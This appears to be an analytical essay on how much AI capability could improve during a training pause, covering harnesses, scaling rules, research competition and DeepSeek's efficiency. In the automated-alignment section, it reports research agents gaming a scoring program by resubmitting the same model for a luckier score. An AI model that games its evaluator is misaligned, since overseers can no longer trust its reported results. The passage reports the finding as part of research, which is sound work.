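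These estimates are probably too high, because Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own and inventors may have published the tests on which their methods did best. But many of the estimates are lower bounds, because the available models differed greatly in size, so some of the errors make them too low. The table shows how much a training pause could matter. Toolformer's fine-tuning takes so little compute that a limit on compute would barely affect it, but a ban on all further training would rule it out.

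### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

A more recent example shows how strongly the software around a model, called a harness, can affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games in which an agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for the same model in two harnesses, with the total cost of each run.

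| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The widely reported comparison, 62.7% versus 99.9%, changes both the harness and the reasoning setting. With the setting held at maximum, changing the harness raises the score by 35.9 points and cuts the cost by a third. At the high setting, it raises the score by 45.1 points and cuts the cost by more than half.

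In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets long (compaction). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

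Astra's result doesn't show that better software makes it that much more capable in general. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, which the standard harness removed. Most users already have it through ChatGPT and Codex, so they have nothing new to gain from it. Memory also matters more than usual in a long game with hidden rules, and hardly at all in a test made up of separate questions.

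A large, real improvement on these games can come with little improvement elsewhere. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% in a like-for-like comparison. But the two models tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on a broad range of tasks. No one can yet convert the harness gain into a compute-equivalent gain, which would require scores in the standard harness from a series of models that differ only in training compute.

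### Separating the harness from the model

NVIDIA reports that its NOOA harness scored 50.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.5, at $17.85 a game. A "skill" (in agent software, usually a reusable set of instructions) added 8.5 points over a simpler approach, and a new memory system added 11.8 points over notes in files. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness scored 85.1% at $13.30 a game. Changing only the model therefore added 34.9 points, far more than either component did, and cut the cost by a quarter.

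The harness may not account for the whole difference between NOOA's 50.2% and the 0.43% that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports for GPT-5.5. ARC Prize measured its figure on the semi-private games, which may not be the ones NVIDIA used. The same problem affects comparisons for AVO, another NVIDIA harness, which reached 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model 30.16% in official testing. NVIDIA warns that the difference between these two scores doesn't measure AVO's contribution, since the reasoning setting and the whole test set-up also differed. A rival harness, VISTA, also completed every level with Opus 5, though AVO needed about 12% fewer actions.

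### Whether newer models leave less to add

If developers train a model to do what a harness used to do, the harness adds less. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) looked for this effect in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, using machine-learning tasks with a public leaderboard of human entries. They kept the model, chip and time limit the same and added the usual parts of a harness step by step.

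The largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code directly, instead of having it write a whole program and see only the error messages. After that change, the choice among four search strategies made little difference. The widest gap was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. On a smaller set of tasks, one agent working in a single long session won medals 55.7% of the time. The rate was 45.2% when that agent was encouraged to delegate work, 52.4% when three agents ran in parallel, and 33.3% when those three could also message each other.

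Brilliantov and colleagues then tested four published harnesses. With the strongest models, none beat the single session. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one had a higher average, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that developers now train models to use coding tools so well that elaborate harnesses have become redundant. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not compare one model before and after such training with everything else fixed. Better selection among attempts could still improve results. When an agent made several independent attempts, the one it chose scored 6.8 points below the best one, although part of that gap is unavoidable noise.

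Step-by-step prompting has lost value in a similar way. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) finds that it brings only marginal gains in models already trained to reason, and that worked examples from the test's own dataset make those models considerably worse. At one level of a spatial test in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), however, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 32.4 points and lowered the older Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points.

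Studies also conflict on whether stronger models gain more from better harnesses. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, cite one comparison in which the most capable of five models gained the most from a better harness on the harder tasks. In another, with ten models, stronger models gained less when repairing reported software faults but more on open-ended programming. Wang and Huang tested five harnesses on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters but could not resolve the conflict, because scores near zero and near the maximum distorted the trend.

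There is a theoretical reason to expect some harnesses to stay useful. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that can carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation. Doing the whole computation without the harness may take a larger model or longer reasoning. During a pause, nobody can train the larger model, so the harness keeps its advantage.

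The evidence suggests that the simple additions have mostly become standard and that elaborate ones now give less on short, well-defined tasks. Long or open-ended tasks probably have more room for improvement. Forecasters should not count the same gain twice, first in the harness and then in the newer model that no longer needs it. Older and smaller models may still have plenty of room for improvement, and strong models could help find it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies strong models that build harnesses for weaker ones whose weights stay fixed.

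### Fine-tuning and automated safety research

If a pause allows fine-tuning, researchers can also change how existing models behave. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce |
|---|---|
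| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Asserting something under pressure that the model knows is false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source provided doesn't support |
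| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it is inappropriate |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounding confident about things the model doesn't know |

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method could train a small model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not train it on answers from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests by the share of the possible improvement it achieved,

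(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The program combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises methods that neglect any one test. Shares of 0.5 and 0.02 give √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1, whereas their ordinary average is 0.26. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

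For each failure, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a safety test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents worked quickly, and most of their methods were variations on published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on work from 2023.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent costs about $4 an hour in API fees, so running five agents for 6.4 hours costs about $128, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The $128 excludes the cost of the chips, the literature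 survey and the people who designed the tests.

The comparison favoured the agents. They tried about 150 methods per failure, while the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. Choosing the best of so many methods also inflates the agents' result. If all 150 were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that people choose the tests and refine the methods that agents find. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to their results.

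In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it raised that version's score in simulated conversations to 65% using only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some safety training, and the score covers only the same ten failures.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, they resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but the agents had not tried hard to avoid detection.

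All of this depends on a test that reliably shows whether a method worked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The pace in Anthropic's study is therefore a reasonable guide to safety research on well-understood failures in small models, but it gives little idea of how fast researchers could solve problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

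## Testing whether competition leaves cheap improvements unexplored

Some of the largest gains from trained models took very little work, such as changing two settings or adding one sentence to a prompt. Companies competing to build the best model have strong reasons to look for such improvements, so it is surprising that they miss any. Competition may push researchers towards the wrong projects, in which case a slowdown would give them time to go back and find many of the improvements they missed. But the companies may also have looked at the remaining improvements and reasonably decided that they weren't worth the time.

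### Two laboratories and two projects

Bryan and Lemus (2017) argue in *The direction of innovation* that firms race to make easy discoveries of lower value, and also favour difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020) give a simple version of the race in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, which can be applied to two AI laboratories.

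Suppose each laboratory can choose a quick project, worth 5 and finished at once, or a slow one that takes a year and is worth 10. Waiting a year lowers the value of the slow project by 10%, to 9. The first laboratory to finish takes the whole reward, and if they choose the same project, each has an even chance of finishing first. Once either project succeeds, the other is worthless. The table shows a laboratory's expected reward.

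| | Rival chooses slow | Rival chooses quick |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory chooses slow | 4.5 | 0 |
| Laboratory chooses quick | 5 | 2.5 |

The two laboratories earn the most in total, 4.5 each, if both choose the slow project. But either can get 5 by switching to the quick project alone, and the one that stays then earns nothing. Both therefore choose the quick project and get 2.5 each, which reduces the total value from 9 to 5. A laboratory without rivals would have chosen the slow project. N laboratories all stay on the slow project only if its discounted value divided by N is greater than the quick project's value, so each new rival makes switching more tempting.

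The assumption that one success makes the other project worthless is extreme. It is close to true of competing optimizers, but the gains from a better optimizer and a better data filter can mostly be combined. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) covers cases where the second project keeps some of its value. In the paper's example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug 6, and whichever comes second loses half its value. Developing the vaccine first gives 10 + 3 = 13, and developing the drug first gives 6 + 5 = 11. Suppose a laboratory working alone needs two years on average for the vaccine and one for the drug, and discounts the future at 10% a year. In the paper's model, two laboratories would then both work on the vaccine. If a third joined them, one of the three would gain by switching to the drug.

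They also estimated the size of the effect from drug development in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. With an efficient choice of projects, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines. Most of that gap arose because firms expected to earn less from a vaccine than it was worth to society. Only 10.2% remained when firms in the model earned that full value, so racing distorted the choice of projects much less than the 74% figure suggests.

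This theory predicts that a competitive field finishes its quick projects and leaves the slow ones. If a "cheap" improvement is one that someone could test in an afternoon, competitors should already have found most of them. The remaining improvements would take months of careful work, such as rewriting training software to suit an unusual architecture, before they produced any benefit. The distortion may be milder in AI than in the example, because only a few companies train frontier models. Bryan and colleagues note that firms with more research capacity are less likely to turn to quick projects, and a large laboratory can assign people to both kinds of project.

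### Crowding into popular problems

A project can also go unexplored because everyone is working on something more fashionable. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show that this can happen even when researchers receive the full value of their discoveries. A researcher who joins a popular problem makes a solution more likely but reduces the expected reward of everyone already working on it, and has no reason to consider that loss.

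Suppose two researchers can each work on a popular problem worth 3 or an unpopular one worth 1.5. A researcher working alone solves either problem with probability 3/8. Two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The total expected value is 3/8 × (3 + 1.5) ≈ 1.69 if they split up and 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 if both choose the popular problem. But when both choose it, each expects half of that, 0.75, which is more than the 3/8 × 1.5 ≈ 0.56 either would expect from switching to the unpopular problem, so both choose the popular one.

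In a rough calculation where researchers never change projects, Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that this kind of crowding loses up to about 20% of the value of research. The loss can be much larger when researchers move between problems, partly because each move has a cost. The model holds the total number of researchers constant, so it is a fair match for a slowdown in which research inputs stay level.

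Competition also changes which problems remain open. Researchers solve the valuable ones too soon, so the rest are worth less on average than if a planner had directed the research. This suggests that the remaining stock contains many modest improvements in unfashionable areas and few large ones. But Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that everyone knows in advance what a solution would be worth. Nobody knew this about spectral descent in 2015, and a field can easily neglect a valuable idea that looks worthless.

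### Haste in structural biology

Direct evidence about research races comes mainly from outside AI. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records how well each proposed shape fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to test whether competition to publish first lowers the quality of research.

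They estimated each project's potential by predicting how many citations the finished structure would receive, using things a researcher could see before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to involve a race between teams than projects at the 10th. Researchers also finished the high-potential projects more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

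Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins are lower quality because those proteins are harder to work on. Controlling for complexity barely changed the result. A better check used structures from federally funded groups that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Only about 20% of these structures ever appear in a journal, against more than 80% of the rest. If difficulty explained the low quality, the link between high potential and low quality should have been just as strong in these groups, but it was weaker. In a survey experiment, researchers who were told that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

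Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by determining the same structures again. This repeated work costs about $120,000 for a typical structure, and Hill and Stein estimate that it has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

The study is good evidence that racing makes researchers careless with the projects they choose, but it does not measure which projects they neglect. In AI, the closest parallel would be a popular method whose first version is badly tuned or incomplete, like the early Muon, which needed weight decay to work well in larger models. Moonshot added it within months, while the race was still going on. If researchers repair most hasty work that quickly, little of it will be left to repair when a slowdown begins.

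### Why rivals may leave little behind

Competition also increases the number of people looking for improvements. The Mises Institute, which promotes free markets, describes an argument by the economist Bento that innovation is a search in which firms don't know how good an opportunity is until they experiment. On this view, more rivals means more experiments. If 30 laboratories each independently have a 10% chance of testing an idea, the chance that nobody tests it is 0.9^30 ≈ 4%.

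Parallel search protects well against one team's oversight, but it does very little about mistakes that all the laboratories share. Their choices of what to test are not independent, because their researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and move between companies. If there is a 30% chance that a shared belief makes all of them dismiss the idea, the chance that nobody tests it is at least 30%, however many laboratories there are.

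The money at stake is another reason to expect a thorough search. On a training run that costs $500 million, a 1% saving is worth $5 million. METR estimates that a 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs $2,500 in labour. Even if the same improvement took a hundred times as much work in a frontier model, the saving would be 20 times the labour cost.

That calculation leaves out the costs of testing and delay. A single trial with 1% of the run's compute costs $5 million, as much as the improvement would save. The laboratory therefore has to rely on much smaller trials, which can mislead. If the finished model will bring in $70 million a week, one week of delay costs fourteen times the saving, so a laboratory in a hurry can be right to skip an improvement it knows is real.

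During a slowdown, a week of delay may matter very little, so the same 1% improvement becomes worth having. Researchers could then find many small improvements quickly, even if skipping them earlier was not a mistake. This may have happened at Anthropic in 2026, when it found many faults in its RL environments after freezing all changes to them. It had good reasons to fix the faults earlier, but also to work on the new environments that kept arriving.

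### Secrecy

Frontier developers publish little about their methods, so an outsider who finds no paper about an idea cannot tell whether nobody has tried it, several companies have tried it and failed, or one of them uses it routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, gave no details of the model's architecture, training compute or training method, citing competition and safety.

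Private testing by companies can greatly reduce an estimate of how many techniques remain unexplored. Suppose a survey of the literature finds 100 techniques with no published test on a large model. If companies have privately tested 80 of them, rejecting 70 and adopting 10, only 20 are unexplored. The 10 adopted techniques are still possible improvements for a laboratory that doesn't know about them, but not for the industry as a whole, because some companies already use them. Muon spread from a public contest, which suggests that the developers who adopted it had no better private optimizer, but this isn't evidence about the companies that didn't adopt it.

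Secrecy also wastes research. When a laboratory keeps a failed test to itself, its rivals may repeat it. If five laboratories each use 1,000 chip-hours on the same failed test, when the first could have reported its result, 4,000 of those hours are wasted. If laboratories shared their failures during a slowdown, they could make discoveries faster without more chips.

### Concentration in computer science papers

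Published papers can at least show whether academic attention has narrowed. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. From each abstract they took the ten most distinctive keywords, counted how many papers shared each one, and calculated a Gini coefficient for every year. If x_1 to x_n are the counts in rising order, then

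G = 2 × (1 × x_1 + 2 × x_2 + … + n × x_n) / (n × (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n)) − (n + 1) / n.

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all keywords get equal attention and approaches 1 when a few get almost all of it. Four keywords with counts of 1, 1, 3 and 3 have a coefficient of 0.25, and counts of 1, 1, 2 and 4 give 0.31. In the real data, the coefficient was flat for decades and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when the Transformer appeared.

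Lu and colleagues also followed researchers between three subfields, AI, systems and theory, assigning each researcher each year to the subfield in which they published most. Of 918,862 changes of subfield, 53.81% ended in AI. That share is unsurprising, given that there were only three subfields and AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. The method also counts someone who alternates between systems and AI papers as moving every time. It misses moves within AI, and those matter most for neglected techniques, as when a researcher abandons an unusual kind of neural network to work on language models.

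To study how ideas come and go, Lu and colleagues treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun is stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It is new in the first year it is stable, and dead after three consecutive years in which it is not. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the Transformer, and it declined after each jump. Lu and colleagues conclude that a bigger breakthrough draws in more of the field's attention and so uses up the variety of ideas that the next breakthrough would have come from.

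A program can count nouns in millions of papers, and Lu and colleagues got similar results when they used phrases. But nouns are a poor proxy for techniques. "Attention" was a common word long before it named a part of neural networks. A researcher who finds a better learning rate for a 2015 design adds no new noun, so the measure misses most research on existing methods. And a noun may fall out of use either because the idea failed or because it became so standard that nobody mentions it any more.

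The study does not establish that the Transformer caused the narrowing. The timing fits, but the field also grew quickly and attracted far more money in the same years. Since about 2023, many researchers have used language models to help write their abstracts, which could make the vocabulary more uniform even if the research is as varied as before. The evidence of exhaustion is weaker still. Lu and colleagues fitted a growth curve that has a period of decline built in, and they say the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion. A noun also has to appear in ten papers the following year to count as stable, so incomplete recent data could lower the latest figures.

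Even if the narrowing is real, it could be efficient, since a field should concentrate on what works. The data also leave out unpublished work in industry, where much of the research on large models takes place. A company could be testing hundreds of old ideas privately while university researchers wrote about the same few. The study therefore makes it more plausible that academic research has neglected some ideas, but it is weak evidence about what frontier laboratories have overlooked.

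### The scaling rule of 2020

In at least one case, rival laboratories missed a large improvement for about two years. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model or use more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of text only in proportion to C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model about 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text.

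Other developers built very large models in similar proportions. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that, as compute increases, parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, a developer should use about 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as much text. The team tested this by training a model called Chinchilla.

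| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla used about the same training compute as Gopher and beat it on most tests with a quarter of the parameters, so it also needed much less compute to run. The larger models had been trained on too little text for their size.

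Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually until training ends. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all models and took some of their readings partway through. At that point a run has not yet trained at the lowest learning rates, so its loss is higher than if it had been planned to end there. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need more text than they do, and the amount of text needed seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

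Tomer Porian and colleagues found a different explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's rule, then corrected three faults. Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the network's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and not retuned the optimizer for each model size. Correcting these faults gave a result close to Chinchilla's rule without changing how the learning rate fell.

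This was easy to miss because leaving out the last layer makes almost no difference in a large model. In GPT-3, that layer has less than half a percent of the parameters. But in a small Transformer with six layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has about 26 million parameters, more than the 19 million in the six layers together. Leaving it out therefore distorts the measurements on small models, and those measurements set the slope of the rule.

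With more time, companies might well have checked the rule in Kaplan's paper before building larger models. OpenAI announced GPT-3 only four months after the paper, and for the next two years companies competed to build ever larger models. Checking the rule would have taken little compute by comparison. A hundred trial runs, each with 0.01% of the compute DeepMind used for Gopher, would have taken 1% of Gopher's total.

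But Kaplan's paper was not careless, and other researchers took four years to fully explain its error. The companies also had a strong commercial reason to find the error, because it made their models more expensive to run. DeepMind published the correction about three months after Gopher, so one competitor did find the error while competition was most intense. The companies' shared trust in a single published rule explains the episode better than haste does. A laboratory with no rivals could have followed the same rule for as long, or perhaps longer. Outsiders cannot rule out that one of the companies noticed the error sooner and kept quiet.

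### DeepSeek under chip limits

In January 2025, many people took the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that its American rivals had neglected efficiency. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made with slower connections to comply with American export rules. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time. On 27 January, NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

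Much of the excitement came from one figure, the roughly $5.6 million cost of V3's final training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the total as 2.788 million chip-hours, which is priced here at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour. That is about 57 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. The figure covers pretraining, an extension that let the model handle longer texts, and further training afterwards. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek later reported spending about $294,000 on the additional training that turned V3 into R1, again excluding the research behind it.

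The $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes trial runs, which are the most interesting part for a slowdown. If DeepSeek had used four times as much compute on experiments as on the final run (an invented ratio), V3 would have needed about $28 million of chip time in total. Another company could then train the model for $5.6 million only if it could copy the finished recipe instead of having to discover it.

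Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that DeepSeek's V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. It estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year, and considers DeepSeek's result impressive but "not highly unusual". But the trend doesn't account for the gap with Llama, which Meta had released only five months earlier. At 3x a year, a tenfold improvement takes ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years. Five months of the trend gives about 1.6x, which leaves a factor of about 6 unexplained.

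Meta's choices probably account for part of it. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion, because Meta preferred an ordinary Transformer that it could train more reliably. A rich company had left out a large published improvement, but other developers had been exploring it for years.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared V3 with the best American models instead. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that training costs normally fell by about 4x a year and that V3 was worse than American models from about a year before by roughly a factor of 2, so a cost about 8 times lower would have been on trend. He put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with 8 times V3's $5.6 million, or about $45 million. His figures are hard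 to check, because the factor of 2 is his own judgement and he gave no exact cost for Sonnet. Amodei was also a competitor arguing for tighter chip controls, and it helped his case if DeepSeek's achievement looked ordinary.

He did credit V3 with real engineering advances. One of them, latent attention, compresses the information the model keeps about earlier text. Another is a new way to balance the load in a mixture of experts. The usual penalty for uneven loads can interfere with learning, so DeepSeek instead made the router slightly less likely to choose busy experts. Epoch AI expects these improvements to help larger models as well, so companies with plenty of chips should have wanted them too.

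DeepSeek had recently developed both methods itself, so they don't show that old ideas were going unused. Other work on V3, such as code that keeps the chips busy while data moves between them, was more useful to DeepSeek than it would have been to a company with faster connections between chips. Chip limits do seem to have directed its researchers towards efficiency, but we would expect any company with sensible priorities to work hardest on whatever it is short of. If a slowdown made chips scarce for everyone, more companies would probably do similar work.

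### Sutskever's argument about scaling

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, blames scaling for the shortage of new ideas. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, while money spent on research might produce nothing. Everyone then did the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas". He also pointed out that AlexNet used only two graphics chips, and that the experiments behind the Transformer used no more than 64.

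Sutskever's argument is a version of Hopenhayn and Squintani's crowding in which safe returns attract people as well as high ones. It may well describe how companies divided their budgets. The examples are less convincing because of survivorship bias. Chinchilla, DeepSeek's latent attention and Muon all date from what he calls the age of scaling. He also has an interest in the argument, since his company has far less computing power than its largest rivals and is betting on new ideas.

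He made these remarks before some large advances. Ten months later, Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 than GPT-5.6 Sol had in the same harness, so the industry does not seem to have been stuck, though outsiders don't know how much of that gain came from scale. Even if he is right, existing methods may have little productive research left, because he thinks AI lacks the ability to learn from few examples as reliably as people do, and that would probably take a fundamentally new idea.

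### Telling neglect from sensible priorities

Neither Chinchilla nor DeepSeek settles the matter, because too little is known about what the companies considered and rejected. Several observations could help.

| What to look at | Result that suggests neglect | Result that suggests sensible priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Costs when the laboratory made its choice | The improvement was worth more than testing and delay would have cost | Testing or delay would have cost more |
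| Internal records | Nobody proposed a test, or managers refused a cheap one | Researchers tested the idea and found little |
| Groups outside the race with similar resources | They find large improvements that the rivals missed | They find much the same improvements |
| A pause in large training runs | Researchers soon find improvements that would have paid even before the pause | They find improvements that pay only because delay has become cheap |
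| A random sample of ideas the laboratory passed over | They gain at least as much per chip-hour as the ideas it pursued | They gain less |

Outsiders could run the test on random ideas without access to company records, but they would need a fair estimate of what laboratories get from their current research. Suppose laboratories get a 1% improvement for every 10,000 chip-hours, including those spent on failed attempts. Researchers choose 50 old ideas at random and spend 10,000 chip-hours on each. At the laboratories' rate, those 500,000 chip-hours would have produced about 50 improvements of 1%, which compound to a factor of 1.01^50 ≈ 1.64. If two of the old ideas work and each gives a 10% improvement, the combined factor is 1.21, and the laboratories were right to pass over the 50 ideas.

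A convincing test would need a sample larger than 50. With two successes in 50, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. At 14%, the same experiment would yield seven successes on average and a combined factor of 1.1^7 ≈ 1.95, which is better than the laboratories' own research.

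## Correcting for improvements that depend on scale

Any test of dozens of old ideas would have to use small models, because nobody can afford that many full-size training runs. But some methods save little compute in a small model and a great deal in a large one, while others lose their advantage as models grow. Gains measured in small experiments therefore need correcting before anyone applies them to a frontier model. Historical rates of progress also need correcting, because they come from years when training runs were growing quickly.

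### Two loss curves

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text. In the revised version of the paper, the best results follow these curves:

LSTM: L(C) = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L(C) = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Above the irreducible 1.9, ten times the compute takes 14% off the loss for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage in compute keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues therefore write the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) instead of a single number. With compute C / f(C), the new method reaches the same loss as the old one does with C:

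L_new(C / f(C)) = L_old(C).

For the two curves above, this works out as

f(C) ≈ C^0.2796 / 4,170.

The power is 1 − 0.067 / 0.093. If the two exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

| LSTM compute C (FLOP) | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain f(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7x |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94x |
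| 10²² | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340x |

Only the first row is within the range of compute that the team tested. Extended to less compute, the curves cross at around 10¹³ FLOP. If the curves still hold at that scale, a researcher limited to training runs below it would have rejected the Transformer.

When the gain grows with scale, its size also depends on which model's compute we hold fixed. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP uses about 365 times as much compute as an equally good Transformer. But to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much. The paper's historical totals seem to use the second comparison, since the curves reproduce them only that way.

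### Accounting for a 22,000x gain

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of models to estimate that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

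| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent the order of tokens | 1.44x |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17x |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05x |

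Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, gave only 7.9x at this size. Published estimates for mixture of experts (2x), better data (3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6x) raise the total to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Extending the loss curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, reveals most of the missing gain.

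| Source | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 8.5 | 72% |
| Change to Chinchilla's rule | 3.7x | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else, including 2x for mixture of experts | 2.6x | 1.4 | 12% |
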